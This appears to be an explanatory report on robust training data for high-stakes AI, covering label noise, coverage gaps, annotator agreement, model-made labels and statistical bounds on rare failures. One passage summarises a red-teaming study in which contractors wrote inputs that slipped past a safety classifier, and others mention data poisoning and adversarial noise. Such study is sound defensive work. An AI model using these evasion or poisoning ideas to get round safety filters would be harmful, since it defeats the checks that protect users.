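# Robust training data for high-stakes AI: what it means, why it is hard to secure, and how it is measured

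## What robust training data means

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. Developers gather examples of a task, called training data, and attach an answer, called a label, to each. They then run an algorithm that searches for a mathematical function, called a model, whose answers match the labels. To build a model that recognises skin cancer, for instance, developers collect photographs of moles labelled "cancer" or "no cancer". How the model classifies a new mole depends heavily on those photographs and labels, so a flaw in them can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

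Real datasets always contain flaws. People mislabel examples, leave out whole groups of cases and sometimes tamper with records, and the world keeps changing after the data are collected. Robust training data are, loosely, data that one can rely on despite these problems. People disagree about any more exact definition, partly because ordinary practice already assumes a good deal about the data.

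### The standard workflow and its assumptions

Developers who train a model from labelled examples nearly always go through the same steps. They collect the examples and label them. They split the collection at random into a training set and a held-out test set, which they keep away from the learning algorithm. They train several candidate models, choose the one with the lowest average error on examples it has not yet seen, and deploy it, which means putting it to work on cases whose answers nobody knows yet. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, describe the mindset as one of competition. Error on the training set is a poor guide to the winner, because a flexible model can fit the random noise in its own examples and look better than it is. Fresh examples give a fairer estimate. (Careful teams re-split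 the training set for choosing among candidates and open the test set only at the end.)

Training itself is an optimisation problem. Write x for an input such as a photograph, y for its label and f for a model. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the model's answer is; in the simplest version it is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Given n examples, the algorithm looks for the f that minimises the mean loss:

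(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Developers want to minimise the expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], over every case the model will meet in use. They cannot compute it because most of those cases have not happened yet, so they minimise the mean loss over the training examples instead, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that this procedure assumes training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) makes the same assumption in its setup, where each example is an independent draw from a single distribution.

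In the skin-cancer model's dataset, ten photographs of the same patient would not be independent, because the tenth adds little to the other nine. The photographs also have to come from the population the model will serve. If they come from a specialist clinic but the model is used in a general practice, the patients, cameras and share of harmless moles may all differ. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift.

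The formula also relies on an unstated assumption that the labels are right. The y is the recorded label, which developers treat as correct for both training and testing and call the ground truth, whether or not it is true. If a doctor wrote "no cancer" next to a melanoma, a model that repeats the doctor's mistake gets a lower loss than one that corrects it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) refers to the "hope" that the test set will serve as a fresh sample, which is not guaranteed. A random split makes the training and test sets resemble each other, but it cannot make either of them resemble the general practice.

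Averaging causes a separate problem, even when the data are perfect. Suppose that 10,000 test photographs include 20 of a rare melanoma. One model misses all 20 and gets everything else right, for an error rate of 0.2 percent. Another catches all 20 but mistakes 30 harmless moles for cancer, for an error rate of 0.3 percent. The standard workflow selects the first model because its error rate is lower. Developers can weight a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm, and Schenk and Kern favour choosing the metric to suit the task. But weighting helps only with mistakes that somebody foresaw and that the examples contain.

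### High-stakes settings

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one with both an average-case measure of how well the model does its task and a notion of "catastrophic failure", something the model must avoid in use. The goal is to avoid those failures while keeping average performance good. The team, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, had powerful future systems in mind, but the definition also fits many current ones. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, transportation, criminal justice and financial services. *What About the Data?* (2024) quotes earlier work on "data cascades", the chains of harm that an early data problem can set off, which adds the prediction of wildlife poaching. Because "catastrophe" is a strong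 word for some errors in these fields, such as unjustly refusing a loan, this report calls a setting high-stakes if a single error can seriously harm people or other living beings, so that good average performance is not enough.

The Redwood experiment shows that a model can perform well on average and still be far from safe. The team trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and set its threshold so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. On ordinary test data, the baseline version let through only 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. Yet contractors who tried to fool it needed an average of only 20 minutes to write an injurious passage that it let through, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes. Training the classifier on passages of this kind raised those times to 44 and 26 minutes, which made failures harder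 to find but did not eliminate them.

Ziegler and colleagues give two reasons why a model may still fail after training. Inputs in deployment may differ from the training data, or a failure may be so rare that it never appears during training, even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Both are problems of coverage, meaning whether the dataset includes the situations in which the model must behave correctly. The definition also makes the generous assumption that someone can reliably recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training. The team chose injuries in stories partly because non-experts can spot them. A very early tumour is harder to recognise, even for a radiologist.

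### Three meanings of data robustness

"Data robustness" has no settled definition, and even the meaning of "robustness" alone varies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that within computer vision the word has meant plain accuracy on held-out tests, resistance to image corruption and resistance to deliberate attack. A standard already adopted in Europe describes it as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which is too broad to test. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes that anyone who uses the word should say what has to stay stable and against which changes. The paper is about AI systems, however, and because a dataset doesn't perform a task as they do, people who call data robust have had to apply the word to the dataset's contents, to the model trained on it, or to the way an organisation looks after it.

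Information-systems researchers and many people in medical AI judge data by its contents. They want it to be accurate, complete and representative of the population in question, and they usually call this data quality. In the classic source, *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) defined quality as fitness for use and asked users what that involved. A first survey of 137 people, most of them business students with work experience, produced 179 attributes of good data, including "robustness". In a second survey, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 attributes. Statistical grouping and a card-sorting exercise then reduced these to fifteen dimensions, which do not include robustness.

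Accuracy came out near the top. Wang and Strong had grouped completeness with accuracy, as a property of the data themselves, but in the first round of sorting, twelve of the eighteen participants grouped it with relevance to the task and only four with accuracy. On the majority's view, you can't tell whether a dataset is complete without knowing what it is for. A set of mole photographs might be complete for a clinic in Oslo but badly incomplete for one in Lagos.

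Their "data consumer", though, was a person. They cite a New York bank whose credit-risk database was only 60 percent complete, so anyone who used it had to double-check the data. A learning algorithm doesn't double-check its data unless somebody builds that in.

Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021), in *Data Excellence for AI*, carried the idea over to machine learning, borrowing from software engineering. They propose four properties:

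- Maintainability: people can keep the data in order over time and at scale, as they do with code.
- Validity: the data help to explain things related to the phenomenon they capture. Education researchers check the validity of school grades, for example, by comparing them with other indicators of how students fare.
- Reliability: the data are internally consistent, and a repeat of the collection would reproduce them.
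- Fidelity: the dataset represents reality accurately and comprehensively.

Labels can be reliable without being valid. Two dermatologists who learned the same mistaken rule will agree on every mole but make the same errors. The complaint behind the list is that an accuracy score measures how well the model fits the dataset, but not how well the dataset represents the world. In 2021 Aroyo and colleagues found no standard metrics for how well a dataset does this. *Metric Hub* (2026) now offers a library of them for medical AI, but notes that developers still rarely report a formal evaluation of their datasets.

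Researchers in statistics, security and privacy tend to use the term differently, to mean that the trained model should change little when the data change. The idea comes from robust statistics, which *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes as the search for methods that can handle outliers and data that depart from the assumed form. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) uses the phrase "training data robustness" in this sense. It focuses mainly on data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately corrupts the training data, and notes that privacy calls for a similar insensitivity, since a model that barely depends on any one record reveals little about it.

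*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) gives the most exact definition. Let D be the dataset, A the learning algorithm, and M(D) the set of all datasets that one might plausibly have had instead. The prediction for a case x is ε-robust if A(D′)(x) is within ε of A(D)(x) for every D′ in M(D). In the paper's example, a company trains a model on its current salaries to decide what to pay new staff, and the model predicts $73,000 for one recruit. The company suspects that discrimination has lowered women's pay by up to $10,000 each. When the model is retrained on each dataset consistent with that suspicion, its predictions for the recruit range from $68,000 to $83,000, so the original prediction is robust for ε = $10,000 but not for ε = $5,000.

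This approach has two limits. First, somebody has to choose M(D), and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is a value judgement. Assuming that men are overpaid, rather than that women are underpaid, can change the conclusion. Second, a stable algorithm can still be wrong. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always answers "no cancer" is stable under any change to the dataset.

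Software engineers and auditors judge robustness by how the data is produced and managed. They want to know whether each record can be traced to its origin, whether anyone maintains the dataset, and who is responsible for it. The good practices that *What About the Data?* collects from earlier research also concern process, such as sanity checks on every external source and strictly controlled labelling. The audits that Owotogbe and colleagues describe use logs, documentation and development records as evidence alongside test results. Wang and Strong's 1996 survey largely left out these concerns. Traceability ranked eleventh of twenty dimensions in importance, but the card-sorters could not agree how to categorise it, and Wang and Strong dropped it.

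*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI in machines such as vehicles and industrial sensors, and separates data quality from data trustworthiness. Quality concerns measurable properties of the data, while trustworthiness is the extent to which "verifiable evidence justifies relying on data" for a specified task, in a given context and at a given time. Two files with identical numbers are equally accurate, but if only one comes with a record of which sensor took the readings and who has edited them since, an engineer has better grounds for relying on that one. This record of origins and changes is called provenance. Gopinath and colleagues state that provenance does not prove that the values are correct. For example, a hospital can have a complete record of who entered a diagnosis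 and when, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

### Data robustness and model robustness

A robust model is also different from robust data. Ben Braiek and Khomh define a model as robust if specified changes to its inputs do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. One simple score divides accuracy on altered inputs by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

Even if the skin-cancer model's developers had confirmed every label by biopsy and photographed every kind of patient the clinic sees, the model could still be fragile. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite an attack in which noise too faint for a human to notice causes a model to label moles as malignant tumours. A model can also be stable when its labels are wrong. Suppose the hospital's records file one type of melanoma under "no cancer", and the developers train on blurred and noisy copies of the photographs.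 The model might reach 95 percent accuracy on clean images and 94 percent on blurred ones, for a score of 0.99. It would still classify that type of melanoma as "no cancer" in both sharp and blurred images, and the accuracy figures would not reveal the error because the test photographs carry the same wrong labels.

It is useful to distinguish robust data from robust models because their problems need different repairs. Developers can often make a model less sensitive to faint noise by changing how they train it, but no change of training method will recover a diagnosis that is consistently wrong in the records, so someone has to go back to the patients or the tissue samples. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) instead treats robustness as a joint property of the data and the model. This view has some merit, since a dataset's effect on decisions can be seen only through a model trained on it.

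In this report, data robustness means how far a dataset supports the behaviour claimed for a model despite errors, gaps, tampering and changes in the world. Data quality keeps its older meaning of fitness for a stated use. Owotogbe and colleagues require a robustness claim to specify the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and the criterion for passing, and a claim about data needs the same precision. For example, a set of clinic photographs might support the claim that a model catches 95 percent of melanomas in pictures from that clinic's cameras, but may give no support to the same claim about pictures people take at home on their phones. Provenance also matters under this definition, because without it nobody can say which errors or what tampering the dataset has to withstand.

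## How collection and labelling put flaws into the data

Developers almost never draw their examples at random from all the cases a model will handle. They use what a hospital has stored, what a satellite happened to photograph or what a partner organisation is willing to share. Even before labelling begins, this choice of source determines which situations the dataset can contain.

### What the source leaves out

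*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports several cases of flawed data collection from interviews with AI developers. A clean-energy team in the United States trained a model on satellite images of the Northeast, then could not apply it at the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution differed. In India, a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and the team learned from them that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Patrols are scarce, so sending them to the wrong place can leave another unprotected. A healthcare developer in India questioned the practice of taking 90 percent of the data from one hospital and expecting the model to work everywhere.

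Gaps also appear when a team carefully collects its own data. Developers often take pictures under controlled conditions because clean examples give better performance. Some eye disease models trained on such images failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the pictures. The training images may have been accurate, but they did not cover dusty lenses. For this reason, a few of the teams that Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed deliberately added noise to their training images.

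A team can fill gaps like these, at some cost, by collecting the missing examples, but other gaps remain however long the team keeps collecting.

### Cases that nobody can record

Some events destroy the equipment that would have recorded them. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports an example from a product owner who works with crash data from vehicle fleets. The most severe crashes wreck the in-vehicle hardware that collects the data. The product owner explained that a team can examine 10,000 crashes and think it understands crashes while "lacking the 10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents".

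Suppose the 10,000 recorded crashes are 90 percent of the total, so that about 1,100 more went unrecorded, and suppose 200 crashes were fatal. On the product owner's figures, only 10 of the fatal crashes are in the file. Deaths then occur in 0.1 percent of the recorded crashes, but in 1.8 percent of all crashes. The file understates the risk by a factor of 18 because it holds 90 percent of all crashes but only 5 percent of the fatal ones, so the factor would be the same for any number of deaths. It would also be the same if the team collected 100,000 crashes with the same hardware. Checking the records one by one won't help either, since every one of them may be correct.

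The percentages are one practitioner's estimate and may not hold for other fleets. The event data recorders in ordinary cars have survived some very violent collisions. Police reports and laboratory crash tests can also supply some of the missing data, though they rarely include the same measurements that the vehicle's own sensors record.

People's data can stop in a similar way. A researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues that one user of a medication tracker for older adults had stopped recording a few days before dying. The researcher worried that gaps in mental-health data might likewise be a sign that someone was getting worse or at risk of suicide. If so, a developer who cleans a dataset by deleting everyone with incomplete records would delete the people most at risk.

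### Why reweighting cannot fill a hole

When a dataset contains too few cases of some kind, developers often make each of those cases count for more. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by

w = (frequency of such cases in deployment) / (frequency of such cases in training)

Suppose 10 percent of the skin-cancer model's training photos come from patients' phones and 90 percent from the clinic, but the model will be used on equal numbers of both. Each phone photo then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clinic photo a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. These weights give the two groups equal influence on the weighted average, matching their equal shares in use.

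If the training set contains no phone pictures, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there is no example to apply it to. The clinic pictures get a weight of 0.5. If the model is wrong on 2 percent of clinic pictures and 30 percent of phone pictures, its true error rate in use is 16 percent, but the weighted error on the training data is 1 percent, an even worse estimate than the unweighted 2 percent.

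Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that the weighted expected loss equals the true one if the training data cover every kind of case that occurs in deployment, and is too low for every possible model if they don't. The proof requires a loss that is always above zero, which holds for the losses that developers usually train with. In a toy experiment, the team trained models to separate red points from blue ones across four squares, using training data from only two of them. Ordinary reweighting still worked in one version of the experiment but failed completely in another.

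Fang and colleagues' own method starts from a small set of real deployment cases. An algorithm separates the cases that resemble the training data from those that don't. The similar cases help to set the weights, and the unfamiliar ones go straight into training. In the toy experiment, one example from each square was enough. But the method needs at least a few real examples from the missing region, which the crash team could not obtain with its own hardware. They add that existing tests for distribution shift are poor at detecting whether some deployment cases are entirely absent from training, so a team has to learn this from people who know the field.

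### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even when people can record the relevant cases, they need a great many of them to show that a failure is rare. Say a model fails on each case with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

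(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in n cases, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So 300 cases without a failure support a bound of 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 2,995 for a bound of 1 in 1,000, counting only critical items such as an amount or an account identifier. A single failure raises the number of cases needed by more than half, to about 47,000 for the bound of 1 in 10,000.

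Only relevant cases count toward the number of examples a team needs. The rare melanoma in the earlier example appeared in 20 of 10,000 photographs, so a team that wanted 30,000 photographs of it would have to collect about 15 million in total. The rule also means that a condition absent from 3,000 of a clinic's photographs could still affect up to 1 in 1,000 of its patients.

The cases must be independent too, so many large datasets provide less evidence than their size suggests. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, applied the rule separately to each driving condition, including rain, for software that detects cars with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser. Their loosest target allowed 1 wrong detection in 100, which takes about 300 independent recordings per condition. The validation sets of two standard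 driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, held 45 drives and 150 scenes respectively. Only 24 of the nuScenes scenes showed rain in daylight, and a detector with no failures in those 24 could still fail in about 12 percent of such scenes.

Both datasets contain thousands of frames, but frames half a second apart show the same cars from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung's test gave a conclusive result in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted every frame as an independent case, but in only 5 when they counted each recording as one case.

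### Instructions, annotators and adjudication

The rule of three assumes that someone can tell a failure from a success, which requires correct labels. A labelling project usually begins with written instructions that list the permitted labels and explain how to handle doubtful cases. Annotators, who may be doctors or hired workers, then apply the instructions. If two annotators disagree, the case may go to adjudication, where a more senior person decides between them or they discuss it until they agree.

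Labelling instructions matter most when the evidence is unclear. A radiologist might write "possible pneumonia" in a report, but a label that allows only "present" or "absent" cannot record that doubt. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) counted possible findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. Another team could reasonably count possible findings as absent and produce a different dataset from the same reports.

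Annotators also make mistakes that are hard to catch. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described lane markings that annotators had put in the wrong place in LiDAR data. The automatic checking script could not detect these errors, and the team could not inspect every marking.

*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of careful adjudication. Two experienced radiologists independently reviewed 769 entries from medical reports that a rule-based program had failed to interpret. They agreed on 763 and settled the other six by consensus. They left 122 entries marked as invalid because the reports did not support a clear answer. Labelling these anyway would have made the dataset look more complete and certain than the reports. But adjudicators see only the entries sent to them, so they will usually miss a mistake that two annotators share.

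### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on labels is to have two people label the same examples and count how often they agree. For rare conditions this count is misleading. Suppose two readers examine 100 scans for a tumour:

| | Reader B: tumour | Reader B: no tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: tumour | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A: no tumour | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

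They agree on 90 scans out of 100. But most of this agreement concerns scans on which neither saw anything, and two readers who rarely report tumours would agree on many of those by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Each reader here reports a tumour on 10 percent of scans. If they did so independently, both would say "tumour" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of scans and "no tumour" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so they would agree by chance on 82 percent (pₑ = 0.82). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. This fits the table, where at least one reader reported a tumour on 15 scans but both did on only 5.

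Kappa depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the readers had agreed on 45 tumours and 45 clear scans, and each had called a different five of the other 10 scans tumours, they would still have agreed on 90 percent of the scans, but kappa would be 0.80. It's therefore best to publish the whole table along with the score.

Yamagishi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities and compared the results with the existing labels in CT-RATE, a large public dataset. Overall agreement was 96.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.884, but for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) agreement was 79.4 percent and kappa only 0.309. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from a vague definition. Some reports mentioned small lymph nodes of no particular importance, which CT-RATE had labelled as lymphadenopathy and the model had not. This vagueness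 matters because enlarged nodes help doctors judge how far a lung cancer has spread.

How researchers handle uncertain cases can change kappa just as much. *GreenRFM* (2026) compared labels from a language model with the official labels of Merlin, another medical imaging dataset. When the researchers left out the uncertain labels, agreement was 98 percent and kappa was 0.94. When they counted uncertain findings as absent, agreement fell only to 91 percent, but kappa fell to 0.43.

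Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong, like the two dermatologists in the previous section who had learned the same wrong rule. Sambasivan and colleagues found that developers in high-stakes fields often lacked the time and expert help to measure how well their annotators agreed.

### Past decisions as labels

Organisations that have made the same kind of decision for years can use those decisions as training labels. An insurer, for example, can train a model on claims its staff accepted or rejected, without paying annotators. One developer in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong 10 to 15 percent of the time, which would make the same share of the labels wrong. The developer saw no way to correct them, partly because two people can look at the same claim and disagree about whether to accept it.

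The estimate is rough, and where experts disagree it's not obvious what "wrong" means, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. "Rejected" accurately records what the insurer did. Treating it as ground truth assumes that the insurer was right, given the rules, workload and evidence of the time. A model trained on the file learns to predict what the staff would have done, including their habits and prejudices, much like the model in the earlier example that learned from salaries lowered by discrimination.

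Past decisions also affect which outcomes the data can include. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its own lending decisions therefore leave its records without repayment outcomes for refused applicants.

When developers of self-driving cars train a model on recordings of human drivers, the recordings alone don't show whether the driving was good behaviour to learn from. The team has to judge that, according to one participant in the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues.

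### Labels made by models

Expert time is expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to label data. Fink and colleagues tested how well this works on CT reports from 2,923 patients examined for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries usually caused by a blood clot. Each report had 14 fields, such as whether there was a clot, where it was and whether the right side of the heart was under strain. The models had to transfer these fields into a table with fixed options.

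The team compared a program with exact-match rules, 22 language models, eight radiologists and a hybrid that ran the rules first and sent only the failures to a language model. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that the method finds) and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | F1 | Time for all reports |
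|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.81 | almost none |
| Radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 32.2 hours |
| Language models only, best two | 0.98 | 6.7 hours (median of all 22) |
| Rules plus language model, median | 0.99 | 1.0 hour |

The choice of model mattered a good deal, since the weakest scored only 0.65. The comparison also favoured the hybrid, because the team accepted the rules' answer as correct wherever a field matched a permitted option and passed the consistency checks, and the hybrid kept that same answer. This advantage is probably small. A random audit of 400 such fields found no errors in the rules' answers, which implies an error rate below about 0.75 percent by the rule of three.

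A more serious limit is that the radiologists and language models in the study were all copying findings from written reports. An answer counted as correct if it matched the report, even if the original radiologist had overlooked a clot, and nobody rechecked the scans. The study is good evidence that language models can transfer findings from structured reports faster than radiologists and at least as accurately, but not that they can find clots on scans.

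Models have done less well on annotation that calls for more judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested leading models of the time on specialised annotation and found that they performed worse than human experts. Prompting them to reason at greater length helped marginally and sometimes made them worse, though accuracy improved when several models discussed the answer. Newer models may well do better, but the results also differ from the Heidelberg study's because the models in that study had to transcribe an expert's conclusion rather than reach one themselves.

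Language models also tend to omit uncertainty expressed in their sources. The hybrid's most common error in Heidelberg was giving a definite value where the adjudicators had left an entry unresolved. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labelled arm and hand X-ray reports with 98.1 to 99.0 percent accuracy but identified only some of the cases that human readers had marked as uncertain.

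Other labelling errors are mostly in one direction. An expert who audited 565 model-made labels for *GreenRFM* judged 340 findings to be present. The model had marked 233 of these as present, 25 as absent and 82 as uncertain or missing. A developer who treated "uncertain or missing" as "absent" would wrongly record 107 of the 340 findings, almost a third, as absent. The model marked only 3 of 171 absent findings as present.

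When a disease is rare, even a fairly low rate of false positives in the labels can make an accurate diagnostic model appear to miss many cases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 had a disease. Suppose the labelling model finds all 1,000 but also labels 10 percent of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill, for a total of 1,900. A diagnostic model that makes no mistakes will flag only the 1,000 who are ill, so when it is scored against these labels, it will appear to catch 53 percent of cases.

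Existing labels are not necessarily better than a language model's. When Yamagishi and colleagues had radiologists review a sample of cases where GPT-5.4 and the existing CT-RATE labels differed, the radiologists agreed with the model in 72 of 97 general cases and 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy cases. These cases can't show overall accuracy, because they leave out any mistakes that both sets of labels share. The team therefore also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports from scratch, again using the report text as the reference. Measured against the radiologists' labels, the existing labels had an average F1 of 0.938, GPT-5.4 had 0.951 and a majority vote of three language models had 0.960.

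Some teams use a model to check labels as well as to make them. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the engineer's team trains a model on its annotations, looks for sequences where the model and the labels disagree strongly, and sends those back for correction. This finds errors on a scale human reviewers can't match. But the model learned from the same kind of annotations, so it will repeat mistakes the annotators make consistently, and the comparison won't flag them.

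### Synthetic examples

Developers can also generate examples themselves, using a simulator or a model that produces new images or records. This can improve coverage. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues used artificial scenarios for rare situations that would be hard to observe on the road.

How much coverage synthetic data adds depends on the data the generator starts from. Another participant pointed out that if a team has only a few real samples, the synthetic ones cluster around them and fail to cover the boundaries between classes. A generator could turn ten photographs of a rare melanoma, all on pale skin, into 30,000 varied pictures that still show almost nothing about how the disease looks on dark skin. Those pictures also wouldn't count as 30,000 cases for the rule of three, because they all derive from the same ten patients. Repeatedly training models on generated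 data causes further problems, which a later section covers.

For some purposes, though, synthetic data are better than measurements. One interviewee trusted synthetic depth data, which give the distance to each point in a scene, more than depth measured outdoors, because the outdoor estimates were unreliable. In a simulated street, the software places every car and wall, so it can supply each distance exactly, which no human annotator could do.

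A simulated street can have exact distances and still be unrealistic, and another participant doubted whether computer-rendered scenes capture real conditions. It therefore makes sense to set different standards for different uses, as one of the interviewed teams did for training and validation data. Engineers could simulate thousands of the severe crashes missing from the fleet's records, but to check the simulations they would need measurements from equally severe real crashes, which destroy the recording hardware.

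## What errors in the data do to a trained model

The share of wrong labels in a dataset is a poor guide to how well a model trained on it will perform, because the effect of the errors depends on whether they are random or shared. If an insurer's staff got 10 percent of past claims wrong through random slips, the model may do nearly as well as one trained on perfect records, since random errors partly cancel out among similar cases. In simple cases one can calculate how much they cancel. Shared errors don't cancel out, so if the staff all misread the same rule, the model will repeat the misreading on new claims.

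### Random label errors

Suppose that every patient is either diseased or healthy, and let p(x) be the true chance that a patient with image x is diseased. Careless recording flips each label with probability r, whatever the image shows. The label "diseased" can then arise in two ways. Either the patient is diseased and the label survives, or the patient is healthy and the label flips:

noisy chance = p(x)(1 − r) + (1 − p(x))r = r + (1 − 2r)p(x)

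With enough data, a flexible model learns this noisy chance, because it is how often the label "diseased" occurs among images like x. At r = 0.2, the model estimates a true risk of 90 percent as 74 percent and a true risk of 10 percent as 26 percent. As long as r is below one half, the estimates move toward 50 percent without crossing it, so the more likely answer and the ranking of patients stay the same. A clinic that calls patients "diseased" above 50 percent, or that examines the 500 patients with the highest scores, would make the same decisions as with correct labels.

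Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain types of deep neural network, the many-layered model behind most current AI, approach the lowest achievable error rate as the data grow, even when some labels are wrong. The result holds if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the probability r of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Below this limit, the correct label has probability 1 − r, which is higher than the probability r/(K − 1) of each wrong label. The limit is 50 percent for two classes and 90 percent for ten.

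The proof assumes that a team can keep collecting data. Flipping a fraction r of the labels at random multiplies the difference in label frequency between any two groups of patients by 1 − 2r. Detecting a difference that is k times smaller takes roughly k² times as many examples, so when both classes are common, a team needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as much data. That is 2.8 times as much if 20 percent of the labels are wrong and 25 times as much if 40 percent are.

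Low decision thresholds cause a different problem, which more data won't solve. They are common in medicine, because doctors would usually rather recheck many healthy people than miss a cancer. Take 100,000 screening images, of which 1 percent show disease, and flip 2 percent of the labels at random:

| | Labelled diseased | Labelled healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
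| Healthy | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,960 | 97,040 | 100,000 |

Two thirds of the "diseased" labels are wrong because there are 99 times as many healthy patients as diseased ones whose labels can flip. According to the formula, a patient with no risk appears to have a risk of 2 percent. If the clinic recalls anyone whose apparent risk is 2 percent or more, it will recall everyone.

A team that knows r can fix this by moving the threshold. A true risk of 2 percent now appears as 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 3.92 percent, so recalling patients at or above that figure restores the intended rule. But this fails if the estimate of r is poor. If the real flip rate were 4 percent, every patient would appear to have a risk of at least 4 percent, and the clinic would again recall everyone.

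### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that all 100,000 labels are right except at one clinic, where the staff recorded all 200 of their diseased patients as healthy. Only 0.2 percent of the labels are wrong, a tenth as many as in the random case, but the dataset has no correctly labelled example of disease from that clinic. If the images reveal which clinic they came from, for example through the tint of its camera, a model can learn to classify every patient there as healthy. No useful decision threshold will then identify the clinic's diseased patients, and more data labelled by the same staff would only reinforce the error.

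If the images don't reveal which clinic they came from, the same 200 errors affect every patient, but less severely. Only 800 of the 1,000 cases of disease are labelled as such, so the model underestimates every risk by about a fifth, and the 2 percent rule catches only patients whose true risk is at least 2.5 percent. A model that can recognise the clinic therefore does worse for that clinic's patients than a cruder model that can't.

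A slightly more general formula covers both situations. Let a be the chance that a healthy patient gets the label "diseased", and b the chance that a diseased patient gets the label "healthy". Then

noisy chance = a + (1 − a − b)p(x)

Random flips are the case a = b = r. At the clinic, a = 0 and b = 1, so the noisy chance is zero however ill the patient is. Many real labelling errors fall between these two cases. In the *GreenRFM* audit described earlier, counting uncertain and missing findings as absent gives b ≈ 0.31 and a ≈ 0.02. If the errors were random within each group, a model trained on these labels with a nominal threshold of 50 percent would report a finding only when the finding's true chance exceeded about 72 percent.

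### Contamination and the breakdown point

Statisticians studied bad data long before machine learning became common, and much of their theory starts from a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Huber assumed that the data come from a mixture,

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution one wants to learn about, ε is the share of contamination, and Q can be any distribution at all. A method is robust in this sense if its answer stays close to the right one for small ε, whatever Q happens to be.

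Random label flips fit this model. Flipping labels with probability r has the same effect as replacing a share 2r of them with fair coin tosses, because half of the tosses give the correct label anyway. So 2 percent random flips amount to 4 percent contamination, where Q consists of real images with coin-toss labels. This Q is fairly harmless because it favours neither label, but Huber's theory also has to allow for much more harmful choices of Q.

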